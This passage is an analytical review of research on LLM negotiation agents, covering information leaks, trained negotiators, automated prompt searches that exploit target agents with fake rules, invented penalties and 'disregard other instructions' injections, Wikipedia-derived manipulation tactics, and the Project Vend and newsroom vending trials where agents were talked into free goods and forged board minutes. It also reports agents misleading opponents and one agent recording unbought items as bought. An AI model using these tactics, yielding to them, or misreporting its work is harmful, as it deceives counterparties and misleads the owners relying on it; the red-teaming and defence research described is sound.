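The simulated sales covered ten cheap goods, such as rice, salt and bananas. In each round, the buyer and the seller sent a price and a short message at the same time. If the buyer's bid was at least as high as the seller's asking price, they traded at the midpoint. Otherwise they tried again, for up to six rounds. Delay carried no penalty, but both got nothing if the last round ended without a deal.

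The researchers split each product's price range in half. For a kilogram of rice, the seller's limit was a random amount between $1.20 and $2.10, and the buyer's was between $2.10 and $3.00, so a profitable deal always existed. Each agent learned either the other side's exact limit or only the range it came from. The researchers ran all four combinations with five models, 80 negotiations each, and the same model always played both sides.

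Economists' models of one-sided knowledge, mostly from the 1980s, predict that the informed side will capture most of the surplus. The table shows the seller's share of the surplus minus the buyer's, so a negative number means that the buyer did better:

| Model | Both know | Only the seller knows | Only the buyer knows | Neither knows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.04 | −0.41 | +0.36 | −0.05 |
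| Claude Opus 4.7 | −0.13 | −0.41 | +0.29 | −0.06 |
| GPT-5.2 | −0.08 | −0.33 | +0.25 | +0.02 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.00 | −0.19 | +0.33 | +0.12 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | −0.14 | −0.17 | +0.30 | +0.19 |

With every model, sellers did worst when they alone knew the other side's limit, and best when only the buyer did.

Comparing these results with the last column shows the effect of a leaked limit. The Sonnet 4.6 buyer got 53% of the surplus when neither side knew the other's limit, and 70% when the seller knew the buyer's. Across the five models, buyers got 15 to 18 percentage points more when the seller knew their limit, and sellers got 5 to 21 points more when the buyer knew theirs. By contrast, disclosing the limit to Liu's scripted counterparty lowered two small models' results by about 30 points.

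### Tough openings, soft replies

The agents' opening offers explain most of this. When both sides knew the limits, 5 to 7% of opening offers went beyond what the other side could accept. Agents that knew only the range typically opened about a fifth of the way in from the end of the range that favored them. For rice, a buyer would bid about $1.38 to a seller whose limit averages $1.65. As a result, 66% of uninformed buyers and 71% of uninformed sellers opened beyond the other side's true limit.

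On the scale of the bicycle sale, where the seller's limit is 60 and the buyer's is 90, the average buyer opens at about 64 and the average seller at about 86 when both know the limits, and they settle near 74. When only the seller knows them, the buyer opens at about 51 and the seller at about 85, and they settle near 70. The buyer concedes more in the second case, but it starts so low that it still gets a better price. The seller also concedes more, although it knows that the buyer could pay 90.

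In one of the published examples, a Sonnet 4.6 buyer wanted a six-pack of water worth $4.88 to it and knew that the seller would accept as little as $3.03. It opened at $3.50, which already offered the seller a quarter of the surplus. It raised its bid twice and paid $4.10 in the third round, with three rounds left. The seller, which knew only a range, got 58% of the surplus.

Miceli-Barone and colleagues suggest an agent that knows a profitable deal exists settles for one instead of pressing for a better one. They compare the uninformed side's stubbornness to a commitment, citing the economist Thomas Schelling's remark that weakness in bargaining can be a strength. The offers fit this explanation, but the experiment did not test it directly.

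The informed agents regularly misled their opponents, so they weren't being generous on principle. GPT-5.2 rated their honesty from 0, for outright lies, to 4, for helping the other side even to their own disadvantage. The averages were between 1.0 and 1.3, where 1 means misleading without technically lying. These scores are rough, since a researcher who rated 20 of the negotiations by hand gave exactly the same score as GPT-5.2 only 27% of the time. The prices, which don't depend on the ratings, show that the misleading messages did not give the informed side an advantage.

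The researchers also ran GPT-5.2 without messages, so the agents saw only each other's prices. When only the seller knew the other side's limit, the price was 0.18 of the surplus below an even split with messages and 0.10 below without them. When only the buyer knew, the price was 0.07 above an even split with messages and 0.06 above without them. The uninformed side therefore did better even when the agents exchanged only prices. The size of the effect is less certain, because the main experiment had found 0.13 where this one found 0.07.

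### The midpoint rule and the price ranges

In the economists' models, the informed side often profits by making a take-it-or-leave-it offer, but it can't do this when both sides make their offers at the same time. Suppose the buyer is about to bid 70 for the bicycle in the last round. The seller's best asking price is then 70, whether the buyer's limit is 80 or 90. Asking for 71 means no deal, and asking for 66 lowers the price to 68. The seller therefore needs to predict the bid, and from the buyer's limit it can learn only how high that bid could go.

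If both sides expect a price of 70, neither gains by naming a different one, and the same is true of any price between the limits. The midpoint rule therefore allows the uninformed side to do well, but it doesn't explain why that happened so consistently. Miceli-Barone and colleagues also tried alternating offers in preliminary runs and found similar behaviour, though they give no figures.

The price ranges may have mattered more. An uninformed rice buyer saw $1.20 in its instructions, while an informed one saw only the seller's true limit. Language models tend to build on whatever numbers they are given, so the low figure may have produced the low opening bid. The ranges also made a tough opening fairly safe, because the buyer knew that any seller could profitably accept $2.10. In most real sales, neither side can be sure that a deal is possible. The experiment did not vary the width of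 the ranges, so it can't separate the effect of ignorance from that of seeing an extreme number.

The uninformed agents' instructions also did not mention that the other side knew their limit, so they could bluff without realising that their opponent could see through it. An agent that has just stated its limit in a message might instead open less boldly or give up the bluff when challenged.

### Training an opponent for profit

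All five models were general-purpose and had no training for this game. Miceli-Barone and colleagues then trained a small open model, Qwen3-8B, to bargain using reinforcement learning, in which a model plays many negotiations and shifts towards the behaviour that earned the highest reward. The reward was the trained side's share of the surplus, or zero if there was no deal. In training, the agent knew its opponent's limit, while the opponent, an untrained copy of the model, knew only a range for the agent's limit. The researchers trained separate buyers and sellers with two methods, GRPO and CISPO, which differ in how they restrain each update.

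Under the conditions they had trained for, the buyers lowered the average price by about 0.45 of the surplus, or nearly 14 in the bicycle sale. The sellers raised it by 0.35 with GRPO and 0.47 with CISPO.

A smaller test, with 80 negotiations per condition, helps to show whether the trained agents were using the limit. The table gives average prices converted to the bicycle sale, for negotiations that ended in a deal. The opponent was always an untrained copy that knew only a range:

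| Agent | Price when it knows the other's limit | Price when it knows only a range |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained buyer | 81 | 80 |
| Buyer trained with GRPO | 71 | 76 |
| Buyer trained with CISPO | 68 | 77 |
| Untrained seller | 78 | 80 |
| Seller trained with GRPO | 88 | 88 |
| Seller trained with CISPO | 91 | 91 |

Knowing the seller's limit did not help the untrained buyer, but it saved the trained buyers about 5 and 9. Some of that difference may arise because the trained buyers had never trained without the limit and so did worse when they lacked it. Even so, this is the study's clearest sign that a language model can learn to use a known limit to get a better price.

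The trained sellers did equally well without knowing the buyer's limit. They demanded very high prices whatever they knew, and the untrained buyer often gave in, even when the price was more than the item was worth to it. In the main comparison, the CISPO seller's average price was slightly above the buyer's limit, so the buyer lost money on the typical deal. An aggressive counterparty has little need to find out an agent's limit if the agent does not keep to it.

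This aggression also reduced the share of negotiations that ended in a deal, by 13 percentage points with the GRPO seller and 28 with the CISPO seller. When the researchers trained one model to play both roles against itself, prices moved in the seller's favour and more negotiations failed. The two sides' combined gains fell by as much as 14% of the available surplus.

The trained agents also became less honest, although the reward did not depend on honesty. On the five-point scale, honesty ratings fell by about 0.35 for the buyers and by 0.44 and 0.72 for the sellers. Ratings from a second judge, built by a different developer, also fell. The change is not always obvious from the wording. In one example, two copies of the model trained against itself exchanged bland remarks about finding a fair price for a bag of salt. The seller opened at $7.00 and they settled at $6.50, although the buyer's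 limit was $6.17.

Removing the messages had mixed effects. The CISPO buyer lost nearly all its price advantage when it knew the seller's limit, while the GRPO buyer lost none. The CISPO seller still got very high prices, but when it knew the buyer's limit, it reached a deal in only 30% of negotiations instead of 76%. A firm that passed on only prices to its agent would therefore block some, but not all, of these opponents' methods.

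Qwen3-8B never fully showed the pattern found in the five general-purpose models, so training did not reverse it. Even before training, its sellers got more than half the surplus in every condition, including when only they knew the other side's limit. The effects of training held for goods priced from a few dollars to several thousand, but the researchers trained only this one small model, with its reasoning switched off. The study therefore doesn't show how well a leading model, once trained, would use knowledge of the other side's limit.

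### Knowing what the other side wants

When a contract has several terms, an agent can also benefit from knowing the other side's priorities, because it can then see which terms to trade. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* tested this with simulated car sales that covered ten terms, including price, model, warranty and delivery date. A large open model, Qwen3-235B, played both sides in 100 negotiations per condition. Informed agents received a ranked list of the other side's priorities, but not its limit.

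Each side's score could range from 0, for a deal no better than walking away, to 1, for its ideal contract. When only the seller had the list, the seller's average fell from 0.45 to 0.40 and the buyer's rose from 0.65 to 0.72. The seller's loss is small enough to be due to chance, but the buyer's gain probably isn't. The talks also failed in 22% of cases instead of 13%. When only the buyer had the list, its average rose by just 0.02.

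The model's written reasoning showed that the agents understood the lists. By the middle of the talks, more than 70% of what informed agents had written about the other side's main priorities was correct. They then tended to give the other side more of what it wanted without getting more of what they wanted themselves. When the two sides wanted different options for the car model, interior, warranty or service package, the buyer got its choice in 63% to 91% of cases. Sellers who gave way on the model or the interior did not get a noticeably higher price in return. The final price depended much more on the first price anyone named than on how much either side cared about price.

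The researchers tried to fix this by making both agents name a concession and a matching demand before every offer. Among informed agents, this raised the share of failed talks from 13% to 20% and did not make the deals more efficient. Each proposal looked sensible on its own, but the agents did not build on them from one round to the next.

An agent takes less risk by revealing its priorities than by revealing its limit, since both sides can use priorities to find a better contract. When both agents had each other's list of priorities, their combined score was 1.15, up from 1.10 when neither had a list. But the buyer's score rose by more than the combined gain, and the seller's fell slightly.

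### When a model gets the exact answer

In *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that some leading models can use hidden information when they are given all of it. In their benchmark, TERMS-Bench, a language model negotiates a price with a program over several rounds of alternating offers. The program has a hidden limit, a level of urgency and a conciliatory, neutral or aggressive stance. With each new offer, it usually moves part of the way towards its limit, and it tends to move further when its urgency is higher. GPT-5.2 words the program's messages but does not influence its decisions.

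Since the researchers knew the program's rules, they could calculate a nearly optimal strategy for an agent that has to infer the hidden traits. They measured how far each model fell short of it and then gave the model extra help. In one version, the model received the best statistical estimate of the traits after each round, including a likely range for the limit. In another, it received the true values. The table shows how much of the shortfall each kind of help removed:

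| Model | Best estimate | True values |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1% | 131% |
| Grok 4.20 | 18% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 18% | 71% |
| GPT-4o-mini | −6% | 2% |

A model can remove more than 100% because the calculated strategy still had to infer the traits. GPT-4o-mini, the model from the MIT competition, gained almost nothing even when it knew everything.

For the three stronger models, the exact values were far more useful than a good estimate. If these models behave the same way elsewhere, a limit stated in a message would help them much more than one inferred from a series of concessions. The comparison is imperfect because the exact values also included the program's urgency and stance.

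The models also handled indirect clues badly. All 13 models in the benchmark earned 0.01 to 0.06 less of the surplus from programs whose wording revealed their stance than from similar programs with neutral wording. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to models conceding too much when the other side was friendly and reacting poorly to pressure. Accurate beliefs did not ensure good results either, since Grok 4.20 judged its opponents most accurately but ranked ninth of the 13 for the share of surplus it captured.

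Opus 4.7 did very well here with full information, but in the experiment by Miceli-Barone and colleagues, an Opus 4.7 seller that knew the buyer's limit got only 28% of the surplus. One likely reason is that the opponents differed. The opponent here is a program that keeps conceding towards its limit, so an agent that knows the limit can tell how long to hold out. In the other experiment, the buyer was a copy of Opus 4.7 that opened with a very low bid.

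The amount of reasoning may also have mattered. Zhang and colleagues used each model's highest reasoning level, where it had one, while Miceli-Barone and colleagues left Claude's extended reasoning off. But GPT-5.5 reasoned before answering in the Miceli-Barone experiment, within a fairly short limit, and still gained nothing from knowing more. Neither study varied the opponent and the amount of reasoning separately, so it is unclear which made the difference.

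An owner therefore can't rely on an opponent not to use what it knows. A supplier whose agent ignores a buyer's disclosed limit this year could switch to a trained negotiator or a short script like Liu's before the contract comes up for renewal. The old messages would still be on file, so if the limit hadn't changed, the new agent could use it from its first offer.

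## Opponents that search for an agent's weaknesses

A counterparty can exploit an agent without knowing its limit or how it works, by trying many approaches and developing the ones that earn the most. Liu's scripted counterparty always used the same seven tactics, so a designer could in principle prepare an agent for all of them, but it is much harder to prepare for an opponent that keeps inventing new ones.

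### Keeping the prompts that earn most

Wang, Politi and colleagues (2026), in *Profit is the Red Team*, built such an opponent out of GPT-5.2. A program improves the prompt that tells the opponent how to bargain, while the target's model and prompt stay the same:

1. Starting from a few prompts, the program writes three variations of each.
2. It has each variation negotiate with the target several times and averages the opponent's profit.
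3. It keeps the four most profitable variations and discards the rest.
4. It repeats this for five rounds and returns the best prompt from the last one.

Each round tests 12 candidates (three variations of each of four prompts), and a full search tests about 60. Because the program keeps any wording that makes money, it needs no list of known tricks and no second model to judge whether a message is manipulative.

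In the main game, the opponent and the target have ten turns to exchange messages and propose ways to split 100. Each has a cost of 30 that the other can't see, so a share below 30 is a loss. A deal leaves a surplus of 40 after both costs, and an even split gives each side 20 of it. If they don't agree, both get zero.

The researchers tested six target models. Each played 20 negotiations against the opponent before the search and 20 after it. The table gives average gains, and its last column shows the target's result after a repair described below:

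| Target | Opponent before search | Opponent after search | Target after search | Target after repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 20.50 | 65.00 | −25.00 | 7.00 |
| Qwen3-32B | 21.00 | 64.45 | −24.45 | 5.00 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 21.50 | 57.85 | −17.85 | 1.55 |
| GLM-4.6 | 22.00 | 55.25 | −15.25 | 4.10 |
| Kimi-K2 | 21.25 | 42.40 | −2.40 | 5.70 |
| GPT-5.2 | 20.25 | 39.10 | −13.10 | 9.30 |

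Before the search, the opponent earned slightly more than an even split. Afterwards, it earned an average of between 39.1 and 65. The target loses money on any deal that earns the opponent more than 40. GPT-OSS-120B accepted 5 out of 100 in all 20 negotiations, although it could have walked away at no cost.

The opponent's extra profit, which ranged from 18.85 to 44.5, is a low estimate of each target's exploitability, because a longer search might have found a way to earn more. Against GPT-OSS-120B, a longer search could have added little, because the opponent's profit was already close to the maximum of 70.

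### Two outcomes behind one average

The opponent earned the least from GPT-5.2, which makes it look like the most resistant target, but about 7 of the 20 negotiations with GPT-5.2 ended without a deal. A deal always adds 40 to the two sides' combined earnings, and a failure adds nothing. For GPT-5.2, the two sides' averages add up to 39.1 − 13.1 = 26, which is 65% of 40, or about 13 deals in 20 negotiations. For the other five targets, the averages add up to exactly 40, so every negotiation ended in a deal.

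In the 13 deals, the opponent gained about 60 on average and GPT-5.2 lost about 20, so GPT-5.2 typically accepted about 10 of the 100. The published confidence interval for the opponent's overall average gain runs from 25.3 to 52.9, almost exactly the range that 13 gains of 60 and 7 of zero would produce.

GPT-5.2 therefore tended either to reach no deal or to give in almost completely. On average it lost more than five times as much as Kimi-K2, which always made a deal and came close to breaking even. An owner who chose between the two models by how little the opponent earned would pick GPT-5.2, even though it lost more.

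The search also raised the opponent's profit in three other games. In one, the opponent rented a computer chip from the target. The chip was worth 80 to the opponent, and the target's cost was 40. GPT-OSS-120B charged about 20, while GPT-5.2 charged about 43 and so kept only about 3 of the 40 surplus. In another game, the two sides could jointly fund a project that cost 100 and was worth 70 to each. GPT-OSS-120B paid the whole 100 every time. In the third, an auction for an item worth 30 to both bidders, the opponent beat GPT-OSS-120B while paying less than 1 on average.

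A search this small is cheap, but the counterparty needs an agent to practise on. It can usually rent the model its opponent uses, but it can't see the owner's prompt. Wang and colleagues gave their target agents only short, basic prompts and searched separately against each model, so their main results don't show how well a tactic developed on one agent would work on another. A supplier that bargains with the same purchasing agent over thousands of small orders could practise on that agent directly.

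People can do this kind of search by hand. The investment firm Paradigm runs a public contest in which entrants write prompts for an agent that negotiates with a fixed baseline agent over how to divide books, hats and balls. The leading entrant reached a mean score of 93.4% after 61 attempts. Some of the gain from repeated attempts is luck, because each score covers only ten games. One entrant scored 87.1% on the public leaderboard with a prompt of 1,794 characters. The same person entered a prompt of the same length in a related hackathon, where Paradigm scored every entry again with fresh random draws, and got 75.1%. Wang and colleagues reduced this problem by testing the winning prompts in 20 new negotiations.

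### False rules and invented penalties

Wang and colleagues grouped the opponent's messages by their wording. In many, the opponent pretended to be an organiser, an auditor or a testing system. In some of these, it falsely claimed that only certain prices were valid, or that the target had confused its own share with the opponent's. In others, it threatened penalties for bargaining too long. In the project game, the opponent sometimes claimed that it could contribute only a small amount, or that the target had to pay first.

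Some messages were ordinary hard bargaining. The opponent opened with very low prices, said another supplier was cheaper, claimed to be in a hurry, or asked for the lowest price the target would take. In the auction, it suggested that both sides bid modestly, but it then bid more than it had proposed.

Wang and colleagues conclude that the opponent relied mainly on negotiating tactics and not on prompt injection, but their own examples make this doubtful. They sort the messages from the main game into six groups, with examples of each. In the examples for three of the groups, the opponent tells the target to disregard other instructions, which is prompt injection by the usual definition. They don't report how often the opponent used each kind of message or how much it gained from each, so it is unclear how much a filter for injected instructions would have helped.

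In Liu's benchmark, false deadlines and made-up rules had almost no effect. One likely reason for the difference is that Liu's counterparty used prepared wording, while the search kept whatever wording worked on a particular model. Both studies tested gpt-oss-120b, which obeyed 30% of Liu's injected instructions but accepted a ruinous split in every negotiation with the opponent that used the search. The comparison is rough because the two tests differ in many other ways, but it suggests that a good result against prepared attacks is weak evidence of how an agent will do against a persistent opponent.

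### Lessons from past failures

Wang and colleagues also used the failures to repair the targets. They gave each target's own model the negotiations in which that target had lost money, and the model wrote a short list of lessons. They put this list at the start of the target's prompt and ran the same opponent against it again.

All six targets went from an average loss to an average gain of between 1.55 and 9.3. The repair took little effort and stopped most of the damage. But the targets had earned close to 20 before the opponent began its search, so even GPT-5.2 recovered less than half of that. Qwen3-32B apparently gained 5 in every negotiation, so it settled for 35 of the 100 and left the opponent 35 of the 40 surplus. It seems to have learned from the lessons to refuse a loss, but not to bargain for a good share.

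The test was also easier than real use would be, because the opponent's prompt suited the old version of the target, and a real counterparty could search again. Wang and colleagues mention preliminary tests of the repaired targets against a new search, but give no figures. They report that the targets did well in most settings, while a minority needed more rounds of search and repair.

The repair could also make an agent turn down an honest counterparty with a real deadline, because the agent has learned to distrust deadlines and official notices. The study did not measure this. Liu's strictest instructions also led a model to reach far fewer deals. Wang and colleagues could check for such refusals by running the repaired targets against the original opponent. In the main game, a line of code that rejected any share below 30 would have prevented every loss without making the model more suspicious.

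Training can change how the model itself bargains. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) tested a buyer built on a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model against sellers who begged for a higher price. Training reduced the share of negotiations in which the buyer went over its budget from 7.81% to 0.20%, and raised the share that ended in a deal from 59% to 77%. GPT-5.4, without this training and with its reasoning switched off, went over budget in only 0.39% of negotiations, but it got worse prices than the trained buyer.

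*Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026) trained the same model to act as a seller facing five buyers. Sales below cost fell from 7.5% to zero, and the seller's share of the surplus rose from 0.19 to 0.77. GPT-5.1 also never sold below cost, but its share was 0.42.

These buyers and sellers did not search for weaknesses in the trained agents. Good results against such opponents can hide a weakness, as with the poker agents of Timbers and colleagues. Researchers would have to run a search like Wang and colleagues' on the trained model to find out whether training really protects it.

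### Thirty thousand tactics from Wikipedia

A search that starts from a few prompts may never reach a very unusual tactic. Microsoft researchers tried to find such tactics by generating a huge variety. In the company's earlier marketplace study, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was nearly immune to the prompt injections that Bansal and colleagues wrote by hand. In the newer study, simply asking a language model for manipulative tactics produced familiar ones, such as extreme opening offers and appeals to authority.

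Huang, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Whimsical Strategies Break AI Agents*, therefore had the model turn Wikipedia articles into bargaining tactics, one article at a time. They used about 2,500 articles, on subjects from game theory to ancient trade routes, and generated roughly 12 tactics from each, or about 30,000 in total. An article on neural networks led to a buyer that claimed a mathematical problem in its payment software prevented it from paying more than $3. Another, which mentioned rising seas, led to a buyer that compared each passing round to a flood and its low offer to a rescue boat.

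The researchers tested the tactics in a very small market. The seller had ten coffee beans, each worth $4 to it. The buyer had $30 and valued each bean at $8. They had five turns to agree, and any price from $4 to $8 could benefit both sides. GPT-5 played the buyer, and three different models played the seller. (The researchers specify that the version was GPT-5.1.)

When GPT-5 played both sides without special tactics, all 1,000 negotiations ended within that range. When the buyer used the generated tactics, sellers made loss-making deals at these rates:

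| Seller | Loss-making deals |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.2% |
| GPT-5 | 0.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 17.1% |

The tactics probably caused GPT-5's losses. It had no losses in 1,000 ordinary negotiations, so its normal loss rate is unlikely to be above 0.3%. The other two models are harder to judge because Huang and colleagues give no results for them against a buyer without tactics. Small models sometimes sell at a loss to ordinary buyers, as the untrained 30-billion-parameter model did in 7.5% of cases. The Wikipedia tactics may therefore account for only part of Qwen3-4B's 17.1% loss rate.

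Huang and colleagues describe the tactics as consistently effective even against leading models, which overstates a success rate of one in 200. That rate may still be high enough to matter. If a buyer could try a new tactic after every failure, with a 0.5% chance of success each time, it would have an even chance of getting a loss-making sale within about 140 attempts. It would probably then reuse the tactics that worked. Huang and colleagues did not report how often a successful tactic worked again, so some of their successes may have been flukes.

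### Was it the strangeness?

Huang and colleagues think the tactics worked because they were unfamiliar. Developers train models on human writing and human judgments of what is threatening, and human testers look for attacks that might fool a person. Few people would believe that an international treaty limits the price of a coffee bean, so models get little practice at rejecting such claims, and a model that has learned to be helpful may act as if they were true.

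This is plausible, and it would explain why models that resist standard sales pressure can fail on something absurd. Huang and colleagues report that sellers held firm against familiar tactics and sometimes named them in their reasoning. But they give no loss rate for familiar tactics, so readers cannot tell how much more effective the strange ones were.

A simpler explanation may be that a false reason why the price can't be higher persuades the seller, whether or not the story around it is strange. Several of the successful tactics make ordinary false claims. The treaty is a made-up rule, the payment software is a spending cap, and the climate crisis that would soon make the beans worthless creates urgency. Wang and colleagues' opponent arrived at similar claims without Wikipedia, in much plainer language. Researchers could test this explanation by giving a seller the same false claim in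 a plain version and a strange one.

Which defence to try depends on the cause. If strangeness is the cause, designers need to train or test agents on a much wider range of stories, and Huang and colleagues suggest using their generator for this. If false claims are the cause, it would help more to give the agent a reliable way to check the counterparty's claims, or to have it ignore any rule stated in the counterparty's messages.

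### Bad prices that count as safe

The coffee-bean test counts a deal as harmful only when the price falls outside the range from $4 to $8. Suppose the seller sells seven beans for $4.10 each. It gains 70 cents, while the buyer gains $27.30. At $6, the buyer could have afforded five beans, and each side would have gained $10. Both deals count as safe, even though the seller gives up nearly all of its profit in the first. The loss rates therefore don't measure how often the tactics got the buyer a better price within the range. They also count a sale at $3.99 the same as one at a few cents.

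Microsoft Research's follow-up, *SocialReasoning-Bench*, instead measured the buyer's share of the surplus, on a scale from 0 to 1. In its market part, an agent buys one product from a seller that runs on Gemini 3 Flash and always opens above the buyer's limit. As buyers, GPT-4.1, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash nearly always reached a deal, but their average scores were close to zero, so they paid almost their full limits even though the sellers needed no special tactics.

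Carelessness explains only part of the result. The benchmark also rates whether an agent gathers information, makes counteroffers and concedes only when it has to. GPT-4.1 did poorly on this in about 95% of the market tasks. The other three models bargained diligently in about 90% of theirs and still got a bad price. The opening price may be one cause, since a buyer that starts with a price above its budget may see talking the seller down to the first price it can afford as a success. Miceli-Barone and colleagues found much more even results when both sides named their prices at the same time.

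Microsoft Research then had the sellers use manipulative tactics, some written by hand and some generated from Wikipedia. Refusals to deal were more common among the buyers than in the benchmark's scheduling task. The buyers that carried on got about the same share as before, which was already so low that the sellers had little more to take.

The manipulation did more damage in the scheduling task, where an agent arranges a meeting for a user who prefers some times to others. GPT-4.1, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash rarely refused to deal with a manipulative counterparty, and they agreed to much worse times than with an honest one. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused more often.

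Extra instructions to work hard for the user helped somewhat. GPT-5.4's score rose by 0.12 in the market and 0.21 in scheduling, while GPT-4.1's hardly changed. According to *SocialReasoning-Bench*, even the improved results were well below what a user should expect. *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026) got further by training small models, with 4 billion parameters, on six sets of negotiation tasks, including both of Microsoft's. In some settings, these models did better than much larger GPT models.

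The leading models in these tests date from the first months of 2026 or earlier. No published study appears to have run Wang and colleagues' search or the Wikipedia tactics against models released in the second half of 2026. GPT-5.2's results in the splitting game suggest that greater capability won't necessarily make a newer model safe.

### An AI shopkeeper and its customers

A shop's customers can search for an agent's weaknesses together, because each can see what worked for the others. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a trial in which Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, was told to make a profit. It chose the stock, set the prices and talked to customers on Slack. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, restocked the shelves and acted as the wholesaler.

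The customers were mostly Anthropic employees, and many of them enjoyed testing the agent, Claudius. They persuaded it to hand out many discount codes, and other customers then used those codes to get lower prices. Claudius also gave away items ranging from a bag of chips to a tungsten cube. One employee pointed out that a 25% staff discount made little sense when 99% of the customers were staff. Claudius agreed and announced it would end the discounts, but was offering them again within days.

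The shop lost money overall. Its steepest loss came from metal cubes, which Claudius bought in large numbers and sold for less than it had paid. According to Anthropic, Claudius had quoted prices without looking up the cost. An agent that doesn't know what an item cost can't set a useful minimum price, so customers may get a bargain without manipulating it, just by accepting its offer.

Anthropic suspected that Claude gave the discounts because its training as a helpful assistant had made it too willing to grant requests. The company proposed stronger instructions, better business software and eventually training for this kind of work.

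In December 2025, Anthropic reported on a second phase, which used Claude Sonnet 4 and then Sonnet 4.5. Claudius could now always see what it had paid for each item. It could collect payment before placing an order, which reduced the risk of nonpayment. It also had instructions to research the price and delivery time of a new product before quoting either. Its prices rose, and weeks with a loss became rare.

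Anthropic also gave Claudius a manager, a second agent called Seymour Cash, which had to approve its financial decisions. Discounts then fell by about 80% and giveaways by half. But the manager approved about eight times as many requests for lenient treatment as it refused. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled, so customers still got money out of the shop. The manager ran on the same underlying model as Claudius and shared many of its weaknesses. Anthropic concluded that the shop may have become profitable despite the manager, and gave more credit to the research tools and fixed procedures.

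The improvement is hard to attribute to any one change. Anthropic introduced new models, tools and instructions over the same period and did not run a version without them for comparison. Employees had also grown tired of asking for discounts, which would have raised profits even if the agent had stayed the same.

Some of them had moved on to other tricks. One persuaded Claudius, without evidence, that a whole department had voted for a particular name for the new manager. Claudius then announced that an employee had become the head of the business, and Anthropic had to step in. Others tried to buy gold bars below the market price. Both agents were also ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions months in advance, until an employee told them that US law forbids it.

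### The newsroom trial

Anthropic then tested the shopkeeper on people outside the company. In November 2025, it installed a machine in the newsroom of The Wall Street Journal for three weeks. The columnist Stern (2025) describes the trial in *We Let AI Run Our Office Vending Machine*. The agent began with $1,000, and the machine had no locks or sensors, so customers were on their honour to pay.

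The first version again used Claude Sonnet 3.7. While only a few people could talk to it, it was strict and said it would not order a PlayStation under any conditions. Then nearly 70 journalists joined the Slack channel. One spent more than 140 messages persuading Claudius that it was a Soviet vending machine, and it announced two hours of free goods. Another told Claudius that it had broken an invented company rule about disclosing people's identities in the chat, and demanded that it stop charging for goods. Claudius set every price to zero. It also ordered a PlayStation, a live fish and several bottles of wine, and gave them all away. By then the business was more than $1,000 in debt.

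According to the full Wall Street Journal account, Stern had to approve everything the first version of the agent bought. The PlayStation therefore got past a human check as well, though everyone knew it was an experiment. The agent itself, however, set the prices to zero.

After a week, Anthropic switched to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and added Seymour Cash. Claudius could now place individual orders of up to $80 without human approval. For a while it turned down requests for lower prices and special items. Then the journalist who had invented the Soviet story posted forged minutes of a board meeting, which suspended Cash's authority and stopped the machine from selling for profit.

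Claudius correctly recognised the document as a probable fraud and warned Cash, who demanded confirmation from a real board member. But after the two agents discussed it further, Cash accepted the board's supposed decision, and everything became free again. The agents had asked for the right evidence but could still change their minds without getting it. A customer who can keep arguing needs to succeed only once, and in this shop one success lowered the price for everybody.

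Anthropic and Andon Labs suggested that Claudius lost track of its goals because the conversation grew too long for it to handle. That may have contributed, but a long conversation also gives customers more chances to manipulate the agent, and the newsroom trial can't separate the two effects. Large losses can also happen in short conversations, since Wang and colleagues' targets accepted ruinous splits within ten turns. Anthropic also told Stern that this version of Claude had fewer safeguards than the public one, so the public version might have done better.

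A later, more limited newsroom trial had a better result. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*, reports that Andon Labs had about 25 journalists at Fortune order conference supplies through an agent called Vendo. They immediately tried to break it. One used Claude to forge a letter from a hotel that named senior colleagues and claimed that a request had official approval, but Vendo rejected it. Vendo also refused to order firearms, marijuana or edible insects.

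When dozens of requests arrived at once, Vendo lost track of several orders, recorded items as bought when they weren't, and then ordered everything the night before the conference. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, which builds these agents, told Fortune that the vending machine at Anthropic had been doing so well after six months that it became a little boring. The article gives no sales figures to support this. It also doesn't identify the model Vendo used or mention whether anyone tried to get a lower price, so the trial is evidence of better resistance to forged documents but not of better bargaining.

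## Adding random noise to offers to hide the limit

A counterparty can fit a curve to an agent's concessions because the same limit always produces the same offers. One proposed defence adds a random amount to each offer, so that many different limits could have produced it. Rani (2026) developed such a method in *Behavioral Privacy Leakage in Agentic Negotiation* and tested it in simulated negotiations.

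In Rani's example, Alice has a private budget of $3,000 and an agent negotiating a health insurance premium for her. Cryptography keeps the insurer from reading the budget, but the insurer still sees the agent offer $2,600, then $2,850, then $2,950. The offers rose by $250 and then by $100. If each further increase is also 40% of the one before, the offers will level off at about $3,017, so the insurer can guess the budget to within $20.

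### Four channels and one standard

Rani lists four ways in which an agent's behaviour can give away its limit:

- Timing: how long the agent takes to reply can show how urgent the deal is or how close the agent is to its limit.
- Trajectory: the path of the offers may be straight or may flatten out, as Alice's did.
- Concessions: large steps suggest that the agent still has a long way to go, and small ones that it is nearly there.
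- Convergence: the number of rounds, and the way the offers settle, show how tight the limit is.

The remedy comes from differential privacy, a standard that statisticians use to publish data without exposing the people in it. In bargaining, it requires two nearby limits to produce nearly the same offers with nearly the same probabilities. For any two nearby limits A and B, and any set of possible offers:

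P(offers, if the limit is A) ≤ e^ε × P(offers, if the limit is B) + δ

Here ε measures the privacy loss and δ is a small allowance for rare failures. Leaving δ aside, an ε of 0.1 means that no sequence of offers is more than 1.11 times as likely under one limit as under the other, so the offers reveal very little. The ratio can reach 2.7 with an ε of 1 and 55 with an ε of 4. The standard's inventors regard values up to 1 as safe, according to *How to Get Actual Privacy and Utility from Privacy Models* (2025).

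### How the agent adds the noise

Rani's agent is a buyer. In each round it does the following:

1. It calculates a planned offer from the standard concession curve, which reaches the limit in the last round.
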